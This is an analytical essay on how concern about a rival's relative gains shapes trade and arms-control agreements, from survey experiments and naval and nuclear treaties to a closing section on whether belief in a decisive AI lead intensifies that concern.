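These figures allow a rough estimate of r. Support was 69 per cent higher when Americans gained jobs than when they lost them, which implies that average support was about 1.6 when they lost jobs. Turning an American loss into a gain therefore raised support by about 1.1 points, while turning the partner's loss into a gain changed it by 0.04. Dividing 0.04 by 1.1 gives an r of about 0.04, though chance could easily have produced a difference that small in either direction. The calculation assumes that the two countries' gains and losses were about the same size on average, and that support rises linearly with how much people value a policy.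 Allowing for sampling error, the average r could be as high as about 0.2. A person with an r of 0.04 refuses a deal only if the partner gains more than 25 times as much, and one with an r of 0.2 only if it gains more than five times as much.

Respondents did care a great deal about which country gained. Only 22 per cent favoured a policy under which one American lost a job and 1,000 foreigners gained one. Mutz and Kim call this preference compatriotism. It need not reflect a concern about relative gains, because a person who ignored foreigners would also oppose the policy, counting only the lost American job.

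An average can also be near zero because people's opposite views cancel out. Mutz and Kim recount an Eastern European folk tale in which God offers a peasant, Vladimir, anything he wishes for, but his neighbour Ivan will get twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his own eyes. If each eye counts as 1 unit, Vladimir gives up 1 so that Ivan loses 2, which makes sense only if Vladimir's r is above 1/2.

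Few people would go that far, but some respondents leaned in that direction. Mutz and Kim had measured "social dominance orientation", a preference for hierarchy over equality among groups. Respondents below the median on this scale preferred the policy that helped both countries, as if their r were negative. Those above the median preferred the one that hurt the partner, as did people who thought that trade helps one country only by hurting the other. Mutz and Kim's estimates imply that people switched from favoring the partner's gain to opposing it about halfway up the social-dominance scale, or about a third of the way up among those who saw trade as zero-sum. The two attitudes were almost uncorrelated.

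The evidence on zero-sum beliefs is harder to interpret. In the October survey, half the sample said that trade helped employment in the partner countries and hurt it in the United States, and under 1 per cent said the reverse. Almost everyone Mutz and Kim classed as seeing trade as zero-sum therefore thought America was losing. When told that both countries would gain jobs, they may not have believed that America would. Respondents thought the United States gained more when the partner country lost jobs than when the partner gained them, although the American gain was the same in both cases. Some of the apparent concern for relative gains may therefore be doubt about America's absolute gain.

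### When the partner gains more

Mutz and Kim varied whether the partner country lost or gained, but they did not ask people to accept a deal in which the partner gained more than their own country, which was Waltz's concern. Yeung and Quek (2022) asked about such a deal in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*. They argue that the earlier test also mixed two reactions, because some people may like their country's lead over a losing partner while others dislike causing the loss.

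They surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, in August 2018, when the United States and China had just begun imposing tariffs on each other. Some respondents read a proposal to remove limits on imports, which would benefit people in both countries. Others read a proposal to impose limits, which would benefit Americans and harm people in the other country. The partner was either China or an unnamed "Country X". About half of each group also learned that the foreigners' gains, or their losses, would be significantly greater than the American gains. Support ran from 0 to 6:

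| Proposal | Partner | Support without the extra information | Support with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain, and the partner gains more | China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Both gain, and the partner gains more | Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Americans gain, and the partner loses more | China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Americans gain, and the partner loses more | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

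When both countries gained, people liked the policy less if China gained more. Their scores fell by 0.71, about a third of the typical spread in answers. If a score of 4 or more counts as support, the share of supporters fell by about 11 percentage points. The fall was smaller for Country X and could plausibly be due to chance.

Yeung and Quek conclude that the concern is particularly strong towards China. The gap between −0.71 and −0.29 supports this, but each group had only about 200 people, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten even if the partner's identity made no difference. Nationalists in the sample showed a stronger concern towards China than towards Country X, which makes the conclusion more plausible.

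The experiment can't give a value for r because it didn't put figures on the gains. If respondents took "significantly greater" to mean twice as much, those who turned against the policy for fear of falling behind have an r above 1/2. If they took it to mean five times as much, their r only has to be above 1/5. The groups without the extra information may already have assumed that China would gain more, in which case the experiment understates concern about relative gains. Even among respondents who knew that China would gain more, average support for removing limits on Chinese goods was above the midpoint of 3.

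The results for harmful policies conflict with Grieco's original formula, which implies that a state should like a policy better as its partner's losses grow. Support fell instead, even when the partner was China. The purely defensive version of the formula comes closer because it predicts no change in support, but it doesn't predict the fall either.

People's answers in their own words help explain it. When they learned that China's losses would exceed America's gains, the share who mentioned the welfare of others rose by 16 percentage points, and most of those who did said they did not want to harm foreigners. The share who worried about retaliation did not rise. A few people apparently objected because the policy would make the world as a whole poorer, which is a different reason from sympathy with the Chinese.

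The respondents were volunteers who answered online, although the results held up when Yeung and Quek reweighted the sample to match the population. The experiment never described a deal in which both countries gained and the United States gained more, so it cannot show whether people value a lead that harms nobody. The survey also named only one foreign country at a time. Snidal's argument implies that Americans should object less to a deal if Europe might take it instead, but no respondent had reason to consider that.

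### Fairness or fear

People might object to unequal gains because they are unfair or because they are dangerous. Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, asked undergraduates at four American universities, and separately members of the public in Virginia, whether they would support an agreement that brought small economic gains to the United States and major ones to another country. Each respondent was randomly assigned Russia, China, Japan or Canada as the other country. People were more willing to accept the deal with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan.

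Everyone in that experiment read about the same lopsided deal, so it measures the effect of the partner rather than the gap and gives no value for r. The ranking of partners still suggests that fear of attack was not behind the answers. If it had been, Russia, which had thousands of nuclear warheads, should have worried people more than Japan, an ally that hosted American troops. Respondents more likely saw China and Japan as economic competitors and thought Russia too poor to be one.

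An earlier experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001), which Yeung and Quek summarise, used twelve scenarios that varied whether the trading partner was an ally or an enemy, whether it was rich or poor, and how the gains were divided. People most wanted to restrict trade when the United States lost ground to a wealthy enemy. This is roughly what we would expect from Grieco's list of influences on k, since a wealthy enemy is both hostile and able to use what it gains.

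People also differ in the rule they apply. Rousseau found that many respondents did not consistently pursue either absolute or relative gains. Some preferred equity, and *Motivations for choice* also describes a mixed strategy of pursuing relative gains when there are gains to divide and absolute gains when there are losses. A single r cannot describe someone who uses this mixed strategy. They might reject the opening deal of 2 and 4, yet accept a loss of 2 to avoid a loss of 3, whatever the partner loses.

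Brutger and Rathbun (2021), in *Fair Share?*, tested the fairness motive directly in a national survey experiment and found what they call asymmetric fairness. People think a deal is unfair when it leaves their own country behind, and are less troubled when it leaves the other country behind. This resembles the purely defensive version of Grieco's formula, but the motive differs. Brutger and Rathbun treat relative-gains concerns as a form of self-interest, because a partner can use its gains to coerce one's own country later, whereas people can think a deal is unfair without seeing any such threat.

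Their title refers to both equality and equity, and the difference suggests a way to distinguish concern about fairness from fear. Equality means equal shares, while equity means shares in proportion to what each side contributes. Suppose B supplies two thirds of the capital and labour for the opening deal. B's 4 units are then an equitable return, so someone who cares about equity has no reason to complain, but someone who fears B's army has as much reason to refuse as before. A government could therefore win over voters who care about equity by explaining the terms, but it would have to change the terms or the military balance to reassure those who fear B.

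ProMarket's *How Race Shapes Americans' Views of Fairness and Trade* (2026) describes a re-analysis of the answers of 2,674 white and Black respondents in Brutger and Rathbun's data. The researchers theorise that the two groups judge fairness in trade differently, because white communities tend to reinforce the belief that the status quo is fair, while Black communities are more sceptical that institutions are neutral. Both groups face the same foreign rivals, so fear of a rival's power gives no obvious reason for their answers to differ, and such a difference would favour the fairness explanation.

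Some evidence for the power motive comes from research on when people see trade as a security issue. *Trading with China, Is It Really a Security Issue?* (Park and Kinne, 2022), an unpublished draft, reports initial results from two online experiments with students at the University of California, Davis, who took part for extra credit. The students read mock news articles about politicians calling trade with China a threat, tariffs imposed in the name of national security, personal economic losses, or the shrinking power gap between the United States and China. The shrinking gap did most to make students see trade as a security issue.

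That fits Grieco's expectation that states in relative decline are more sensitive to a partner's gains. But mentioning the economic drawbacks of trade also made students see it as a security issue, even when the partner was Canada, so people may use security language to express an ordinary economic complaint. The experiments measured whether students saw a threat, and a person can see one and still want the trade. Students at one university also don't represent the country well, although Park and Kinne cite a wider survey from 2013 in which 59 per cent of Americans were more concerned about China's economic strength and 28 per cent about its military strength.

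Across these studies, attachment to one's own country is the strongest and most consistent motive. People also moderately dislike being left behind. Fear of a rival's power has some additional effect when the rival is China, though the size of that effect is uncertain, and it did not lead the average respondent to want China harmed.

### Three American decisions about Japan

Governments, unlike survey respondents, face the consequences of refusing a deal. The best-known study of a government's behaviour is Mastanduno (1991), which examines how the United States responded to Japanese industrial policy in the late 1980s. Japan was an ally, but many Americans thought it was overtaking them. Mastanduno compared US decisions on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

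In 1988, the United States and Japan agreed to develop a fighter for Japan, the FS-X, based on the American F-16. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department feared that Japanese firms would use what they learned to build a civil aircraft industry. The new Bush administration reopened the terms in 1989 and went ahead after obtaining a guaranteed share of the production work for American companies and limits on the software Japan would receive.

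For satellites, the administration used a trade law that allowed retaliation against foreign barriers. Japan had been reserving government purchases for its own manufacturers to build up an industry. In 1990 it agreed to let foreign companies bid on most of those purchases, but not on research satellites.

High-definition television ended differently. Japanese firms were ahead, and American electronics companies asked for federal money to catch up, arguing that the screens and chips would matter for other industries and for defence. The administration declined, largely because it objected to the government choosing which industries to support.

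Mastanduno found concern about Japan's relative gains in the debates over all three, but it shaped policy only on aircraft and satellites. Yeung and Quek quote his conclusion that the American policy process showed "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior". The rival, the administration and the period were the same in each case, so a fixed r towards Japan cannot by itself explain the different results.

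The cost of each option helps to explain what the government did. Opening Japan's satellite market would increase American sales and reduce Japanese ones, so a government would want it at any r, including 0. In television, the government would have had to spend its own money to hold Japan back. Suppose a subsidy costs 3 units, brings American firms 2, and takes 5 from Japanese firms. It is worth −1 + 5r to the United States, so the government would pay for it only if r were above 0.2. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a government that talks constantly about a rival's progress can still refuse to pay much to slow it.

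Of the three cases, the FS-X is the strongest evidence of relative-gains concerns, because Washington risked losing a deal it had already made in order to limit what Japan learned. Even in this case, the concern changed the terms but did not prevent the agreement. Many critics wanted Japan to buy finished F-16s instead, which would have given American factories more work, so absolute gains also gave them a reason to object. The case gives no estimate of r because nobody could say what the knowledge was worth to either country.

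Fearon's doubt about Mastanduno's evidence also remains. The officials may have minded Japan's lead only because American firms would lose sales later. Three decisions by one government about one ally cannot settle the question.

### How far public attitudes bind leaders

The FS-X dispute also shows how a legislature can oppose a president. Congress passed a resolution adding further conditions to the agreement, and President Bush vetoed it. In September 1989 the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. The House of Representatives would also have had to override it for the conditions to take effect.

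Leaders need the consent of particular people, whose r may be far from the average. A treaty requires the support of two thirds of the senators who vote, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Even if average r is close to 0 because positive and negative values cancel out, as in Mutz and Kim's results, a minority with a high r can still defeat an agreement. Their results make this likely, because Republicans supported trade more than Democrats did when the partner lost jobs, while Democrats supported it more when both countries gained. A president from either party may therefore struggle to win two thirds of the vote for an agreement that helps both countries.

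Voters also rarely know how the gains from an agreement are divided. Researchers gave participants this information in the experiments, but voters learn it from politicians, who can stress their own country's benefits or the partner's. In 2013 only 11 per cent of Mutz and Kim's sample believed that trade created jobs on both sides, although economists generally hold that trade benefits both countries. In 2016 both main presidential candidates opposed major trade agreements, and Donald Trump told voters that America was already in a trade war and losing.

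Leaders may also influence voters. Benjamin Fordham and Katja Kleinberg suggested that people first adopt the trade opinions of groups they feel attached to, and then form matching beliefs about whether trade helps or hurts the country. Mutz and Kim's experiment shows that changing beliefs about how trade affects the country changes support for it, but it doesn't show who gives people those beliefs outside a survey. If leaders do, they are partly responsible for the public hostility to a rival's gains that constrains them, and a leader who wanted an agreement could try to reduce it.

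Specialists may also be less worried than voters. Park and Kinne cite a 2020 Pew survey in which the American public was much more concerned about China's growing power and influence than international relations scholars were. But scholars don't negotiate agreements, and officials who read intelligence on how a rival uses its gains could be more worried than either group.

The participants in all these experiments were Americans. A deal with China also needs the consent of Chinese leaders, who face no contested national election and are influenced differently by public opinion. A low r among American voters is therefore weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept a smaller share.

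## Can an agreement keep the balance unchanged?

Negotiators rarely know how much each government minds the other's gains, but they can write terms that make that concern matter less. A state with an r below 1 never refuses equal gains, so the obvious choice is a parity rule, which keeps the parties' gains or forces in a fixed proportion.

### Equal amounts and equal percentages

"Equal" has a single meaning only if the parties start level. Suppose A has 10 units of wealth, B has 30, and a deal will create 8 more:

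| Split (A, B) | Wealth afterwards | Gap | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 12 and 36 | 24 | 25% |
| 3 and 5 | 13 and 35 | 22 | 27% |
| 4 and 4 | 14 and 34 | 20 | 29% |

An equal split keeps the gap at 20 and a proportional split keeps A's share at a quarter, but no split does both. If A measures gains in units, it refuses the proportional split when its r is above a third. If B measures gains in percentages, it refuses the equal split when its r is above a third, because its wealth grows by 13 per cent and A's by 40. Giving 3 to A and 5 to B raises the thresholds to 0.6 for A and 0.56 for B. Two governments with an r of 0.5 would both accept that split, though neither would call it equal, and they would still have to bargain over which rule to use.

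The choice matters even more when states cut weapons. Suppose A has 1,000 missiles and B has 3,000:

| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | Gap | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3 to 1 |
| Each scraps 500 | 500 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 5 to 1 |
| Each scraps half | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 3 to 1 |
| Each keeps 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | None |

A gives up the same 500 missiles under every rule, yet its position ranges from hopeless to level.

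### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battle fleets they could barely afford. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, they agreed with France and Italy to limit capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty text published by Britain's Foreign Office in 1924 gives the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies is 5:5:3.

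A fixed ratio allowed the negotiators to change the totals without reopening the main quarrel. The Americans first proposed 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. Japan insisted on keeping a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, so the other two received ships in compensation. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), Britain could build two new ones. All three totals rose by 5 per cent.

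Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of American tonnage and got 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Japanese planners thought an American fleet crossing the Pacific would have to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defending fleet to win. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 per cent and 1.67 times at 60 per cent.

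Japan accepted because it compared the ratio with the likely result of a naval race. The head of its delegation, Naval Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits on Japan would also oblige the Americans to shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japanese moderates also worried about the cost. According to Wikipedia's article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan started with 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States, and its national income was 18 per cent of America's. With so much less income, Japan could hardly expect to keep a fleet three fifths the size of America's in a building race.

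Washington also promised not to fortify Guam and the Philippines any further, and Japan accepted similar limits on some of its own islands. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Japan agreed in return for the promise about Guam. The concession on bases made up for Japan's shortfall in ships, because a fleet without a nearby base is weaker than its tonnage suggests.

The bargain lasted until Japan's leaders stopped believing in it. Many naval officers had always resented the ratio, and in 1930 another treaty extended limits to cruisers and smaller ships. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, war with the United States looked more likely. The United States had built far fewer smaller ships than it was allowed, but in 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to the limit, so Japan could no longer count on the American fleet staying below it. Japan asked for equal limits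 instead of a ratio. Britain and the United States refused because they had to guard more than one ocean, so equal limits would have given Japan superiority in its own waters.

In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of over 60,000 tons. The Americans responded in 1940 with a law to expand their navy by about 70 per cent. By 1941 Japanese naval staff expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength to about 30 per cent by 1944. Katō had been right that Japan would fall behind in a race, but the forecast helped persuade his successors to fight before the gap grew that wide.

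### The American demand for equal numbers

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of SALT I that dealt with offensive weapons, froze the launchers for long-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union each had or was building, leaving the United States with fewer. The United States had 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines, or 1,710 in all. The Soviet Union had 1,618 on land and 740 on submarines, or 2,358 in all. Either side could add submarine launchers only by scrapping older ones.

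Critics complained that this gave Moscow an advantage. In a message published by the U.S. State Department, the White House called the charge "sheer demagoguery", because the agreement gave the Soviets nothing that they could not have built anyway. The critics were comparing the two countries' totals, while the White House was comparing the agreement with what would have happened without it. If the Soviet Union would otherwise have added 200 launchers a year for five years, and the United States, which had none under construction, would have added none, the freeze left the Americans 648 launchers behind instead of 1,648. That would be a relative gain of 1,000 launchers for the United States.

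Senator Henry Jackson wanted a different rule for the next treaty. His amendment asked the president to seek a treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels below Soviet ones. "What is wrong with parity", he asked the Senate (excerpted in Arms Control Wonk, 2009), by which he meant equal numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 (Voteview, *Key Vote 92nd Congress*). Jackson's count left out heavy bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many, and the multiple warheads it was already fitting to its missiles.

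The United States aimed for equal numbers in SALT II, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok that each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The 1979 treaty would have lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250. The Soviet Union then had 2,504 and the United States 2,283, so the Soviets would have had to scrap 254 and the Americans 33.

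Once the totals were equal, it mattered more which weapons were counted. Firmage and Henry pointed out that the Vladivostok ceiling omitted American aircraft in Europe that could strike the Soviet heartland, as well as British and French nuclear forces. The Americans, for their part, complained about the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that Moscow classed as medium-range. Stephen Croker traced the controversy from 1974 to 1979 and found that it divided officials in Washington as well as the two governments. The Backfire stayed outside the ceiling, and Brezhnev promised to build no more than 30 a year. Six years at that rate would add 180 aircraft, or 8 per cent of the Soviet total. Proposals to limit the computing power that countries use for AI raise the same question of what to count.

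A limit on numbers also gives each side a reason to improve the weapons it may keep. The Interim Agreement let both sides modernise their missiles if silo dimensions grew by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Increasing both width and depth by 15 per cent raises a silo's volume by 52 per cent. The Soviet delegation refused to define a "heavy" missile, so the Americans announced their own definition, which did not bind Moscow. The Soviet Union later replaced many of its light missiles with much larger ones. The Washington treaty did not count aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons, and Japan promptly designed one below that limit.

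The Senate never voted on SALT II, but both governments broadly kept to its ceilings. When Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986, he accused Moscow of showing no real restraint. He still kept Jackson's rule, saying that if the threat did not change much, the United States would deploy no more delivery vehicles or ballistic-missile warheads than the Soviets, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

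### Unequal cuts to a common level

A state with more weapons must scrap more to reach a common ceiling, so it needs a reason to agree. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The trade was less lopsided than these totals because American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, whereas the Soviet missiles threatened America's allies and could not reach most of the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on arms.

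A ban is simpler to check than a ceiling, because a single missile is proof of a breach. But hidden weapons matter more when fewer are allowed. A hundred secret missiles would add 10 per cent to a permitted force of 1,000, while under a ban they would give the cheater a monopoly. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, an accusation Russia denied. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles.

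The START I treaty of 1991 combined equal totals with a special cut to the Soviet weapon that most worried the United States. Each country could have 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. According to PNND, a network of legislators who favour disarmament, the Soviets also promised to eliminate 22 launchers for their largest missile, the SS-18, every year for seven years. That halved the force from 308 to 154. To limit gains in quality, the treaty text (State Department, *START Treaty*) also caps the total payload of each side's missiles at 3,600 tons.

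The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty of 1990 set equal ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, including 20,000 tanks each. The Warsaw Pact had many more tanks and guns, so it had to scrap more. Before signing, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply. A larger problem arose in 1991, when the Warsaw Pact dissolved and the Soviet Union broke up, because the treaty was designed to balance two blocs. Russia's share of the eastern allowance was about 6,400 tanks, and several of its former allies later joined NATO. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

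### Tariffs and space contracts

Trade agreements more often balance changes in tariffs than tariff levels. Under GATT, a government that cut its tariffs expected concessions of similar value in return. If A halved its tariff on $400 million of imports from B, B might halve its tariff on $400 million of imports from A, or cut its tariff by a quarter on $800 million. Members also had to offer each tariff cut to all other members, so a third country could gain without making a concession in return. To limit this, governments usually negotiated the tariff on each product with its main supplier, which would receive most of the benefit.

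Equal percentage cuts also caused disputes in tariff negotiations. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the Americans proposed that everyone halve their industrial tariffs. The European Community objected that a halved American tariff of 50 per cent would still be 25 per cent, while a European tariff of 12 per cent would fall to 6. In the Tokyo Round, Switzerland proposed a formula that cuts high tariffs by a larger percentage, turning a tariff of t per cent into 14t/(14 + t). This reduces the 50 per cent tariff to 10.9 per cent and the 12 per cent tariff to 6.5.

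This kind of reciprocity is a poor guide to relative gains. It treats a tariff cut as a loss for the country that makes it, even though the cut lowers prices for that country's consumers, and it balances sales rather than wealth or power. It may still help a government that needs to show voters and exporters that it got something in return.

The European Space Agency applies a stricter rule to contracts, trying to give each member's companies a share that matches the member's share of contributions. If a country pays 20 per cent of the budget and its firms win 18 per cent of the contracts, its return coefficient is 0.9, and the agency tries to bring it closer to 1. A large country gets more money back than a small one, but neither profits at the other's expense. The agency also weights contracts by their technological interest, since working on an engine teaches a firm more than pouring concrete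 for a launch pad.

Spreading the work means the agency cannot always choose the cheapest supplier. If this raises prices by 10 per cent, the same budget buys about 9 per cent less. Members evidently think the balance is worth paying for. But a minister who cared only about jobs at home would want the same rule, so the rule is weak evidence that members mind one another's gains.

### Freezing a balance that is moving

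Suppose A has 100 warships, B has 60, and B gains 10 on A every year. B would draw level in four years, so a ten-year treaty that fixed the ratio at 5:3 would keep B behind for six years longer. A should welcome the treaty for the same reason. A common ceiling of 100 suits B better because it lets B catch up with A, though not overtake it.

A state that has lost ground may also object to a freeze if it hopes to recover. The United States had been far ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles in the early 1960s, and Jackson's side thought a permanent freeze at the 1972 numbers would turn a temporary setback into a lasting one. The White House shared some of this reluctance. Its message defended SALT I as a way to slow the Soviets while the Americans prepared "a major new program". Both sides in Washington could therefore accept a freeze that lasted only five years.

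Expiry dates and exit clauses make such bargains easier to sign. Under the Interim Agreement, either side could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Americans added that failure to agree on fuller limits within five years could also justify leaving the treaty on missile defences.

A notice period gives the other side time to respond. Suppose A and B can each build 10 missiles a month, but A needs six months to restart its factories. If B can leave without notice and starts building that day, A falls 60 behind. If B must keep to the limits for six months after giving notice, A can restart its factories in that time and stay level. A notice period does nothing against a state that cheats in secret, and it lets a state that expects to gain from a race leave legally, as Japan did.

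### New START and the third parties

The New START treaty of 2010 avoided many of the older disputes about equality. It had no layers of sublimits, so each side could choose its own mix of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2016). Each could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 delivery vehicles. But the United States and Russia still have more than 5,000 warheads each, including stored and short-range ones, and either could load some stored warheads onto existing missiles faster than it could build new missiles.

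The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it got no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, as Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported six months later. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Any such deal would have ended in August.

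Third parties make the arithmetic harder. Some American strategists want forces large enough to deter Russia and China together. Russia says that it cannot ignore the British and French arsenals, and Moscow made a similar claim in 1972, when it asserted a right to more submarines if America's allies built more. Take both positions to the limit. If the United States insists on matching Russia plus China, and Russia insists on matching the United States plus Britain and France, then

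US = Russia + China and Russia = US + Britain and France.

Substituting one equation into the other gives China + Britain and France = 0, so no pair of ceilings satisfies both demands as long as any of those three countries has nuclear weapons. Neither government has formally demanded that much, but any move towards these positions narrows the range of deals both would accept.

China has long objected that the two larger powers must cut first. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts its arsenal at a little over 600 warheads. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told Fox News that Beijing asks whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. If the United States did so and China stopped at 600, the American advantage would fall from over eight to one to about five to one. China could reach the same ratio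 without any American cuts by building 400 more warheads, so a freeze now has little appeal for it.

Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but set no limits on their arsenals. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. China may have softened its position, but one omission is weak evidence, and a Chinese spokesman had earlier called three-way disarmament talks unreasonable and unrealistic. Beijing would prefer the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale*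 (2026). China already makes that promise, so the others would make most of the concessions.

Xi also proposed a channel for communicating in a crisis. The three governments could set one up without agreeing on any ratio, because it would not change their arsenals.

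## Why belief in a decisive AI lead strengthens the concern

Parity rules can survive small errors. If one navy secretly builds two battleships too many, the other can find out and build two of its own. Some people who study advanced AI expect no such chance to catch up, because a short lead there could become permanent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough for "complete world domination".

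Bostrom thought much depended on how fast AI would progress after reaching roughly human ability. Suppose the second project is six months behind the first. If going from human ability to something far beyond it takes ten years, the two projects will be at a similar stage throughout, but if it takes three months, the first will finish before the second starts.

Nobody knows whether a decisive AI lead is possible, and the nearest precedent gives the idea little support. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and could not prevent a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia or the blockade of Berlin. But governments act on what they believe, and a government that believes a decisive lead is possible loses most of the reasons given in earlier sections for not worrying much about a partner's gains.

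### What the belief changes

The opening deal moves A from 10 units to 12 and B from 10 to 14. If the units measure AI capability, what happens next depends on how much existing capability speeds up further progress. The table shows each state's capability after seven years if it gains 1 unit a year, if it grows continuously at 10 per cent a year, or if its growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, from 10 per cent a year at 10 units to 20 per cent at 20 units.

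| How capability grows | A with the deal | B with the deal | Each without the deal | A refuses if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a year | 19 | 21 | 17 | 0.5 |
| 10% a year | 24 | 28 | 20 | 0.5 |
| At a rate that rises with capability | 75 | 700 | 33 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the deal more than doubles what A ends up with, yet A refuses it even if it cares very little about relative gains. This growth could not continue, since B's capability would become infinite within two months of the seventh year, but B could be far ahead before it reached any limit.

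Turning an AI lead into military power may also take little extra spending. By Morrow's reasoning, r is small in ordinary trade because a partner spends only a little of its gains on arms. But an AI system that finds flaws in software can help to repair a power grid or to attack a rival's, with little further investment. If most of B's gain adds to its military strength, r is close to 1, and A should refuse almost any deal that gives B more than A.

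A decisive lead would weaken nuclear deterrence too. In the illustration based on Powell's argument, a guaranteed victory was worth only 12 units to B. Suppose B would lose 100 units to nuclear retaliation. If B came to think that AI could find its rival's submarines and disable the rival's command network, it would see retaliation as less likely. B would expect to gain from attacking once it put the chance of retaliation below 12 per cent, because its expected loss would then be less than 12 units.

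Snidal's argument that additional states dilute the concern also loses force. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, so each government has one rival that matters, and the two-state thresholds apply. A state that expects the winner to dominate all the others gets little reassurance from being ahead of everyone except that rival.

The remaining change is to repeated play. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma again, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose a state that cheats has a chance q of gaining a decisive lead before the other side can respond, and that it then receives 5 in every later round. Otherwise the trigger strategy punishes it as before. The state keeps the agreement only if

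δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q).

To keep its word, a government needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 if q is 0, 0.63 if q is 0.2 and 0.83 if q is 0.4. If q is 0.5 or more, no government that discounts the future at all will keep its word. If governments expect the race to end, the game also has a last round, which undermines cooperation in the rounds before it.

The two sides also cannot easily solve this problem by dividing the gains, as Fearon thought they usually could. The leader cannot hand over half of a decisive lead, and whether it kept a promise to share the benefits afterwards would depend on its goodwill. So even a rational egoist, with an r of 0, has reason to refuse an agreement that might help its partner gain a decisive lead first.

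### How far AI speeds up AI research

The belief depends most on the first of these claims, that a lead compounds, and there is now some evidence about it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

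Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to produce these figures. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude studied how staff did them, and separate Claude models graded the degree of automation. The figure is also a share of tasks, so it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when such help would be enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or more computing power. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find the next algorithm. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities:

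1. How much better algorithms raise capability. If a developer needs 1 per cent less computing power to reach a given level, its models score about 0.065 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests.
2. How much capability raises research productivity. Since coding agents appeared, each point on the index has added roughly 9 per cent, so 0.065 points add about 0.6 per cent.
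3. How much extra research improves algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 per cent more effort eventually brings about 1 per cent more efficiency.

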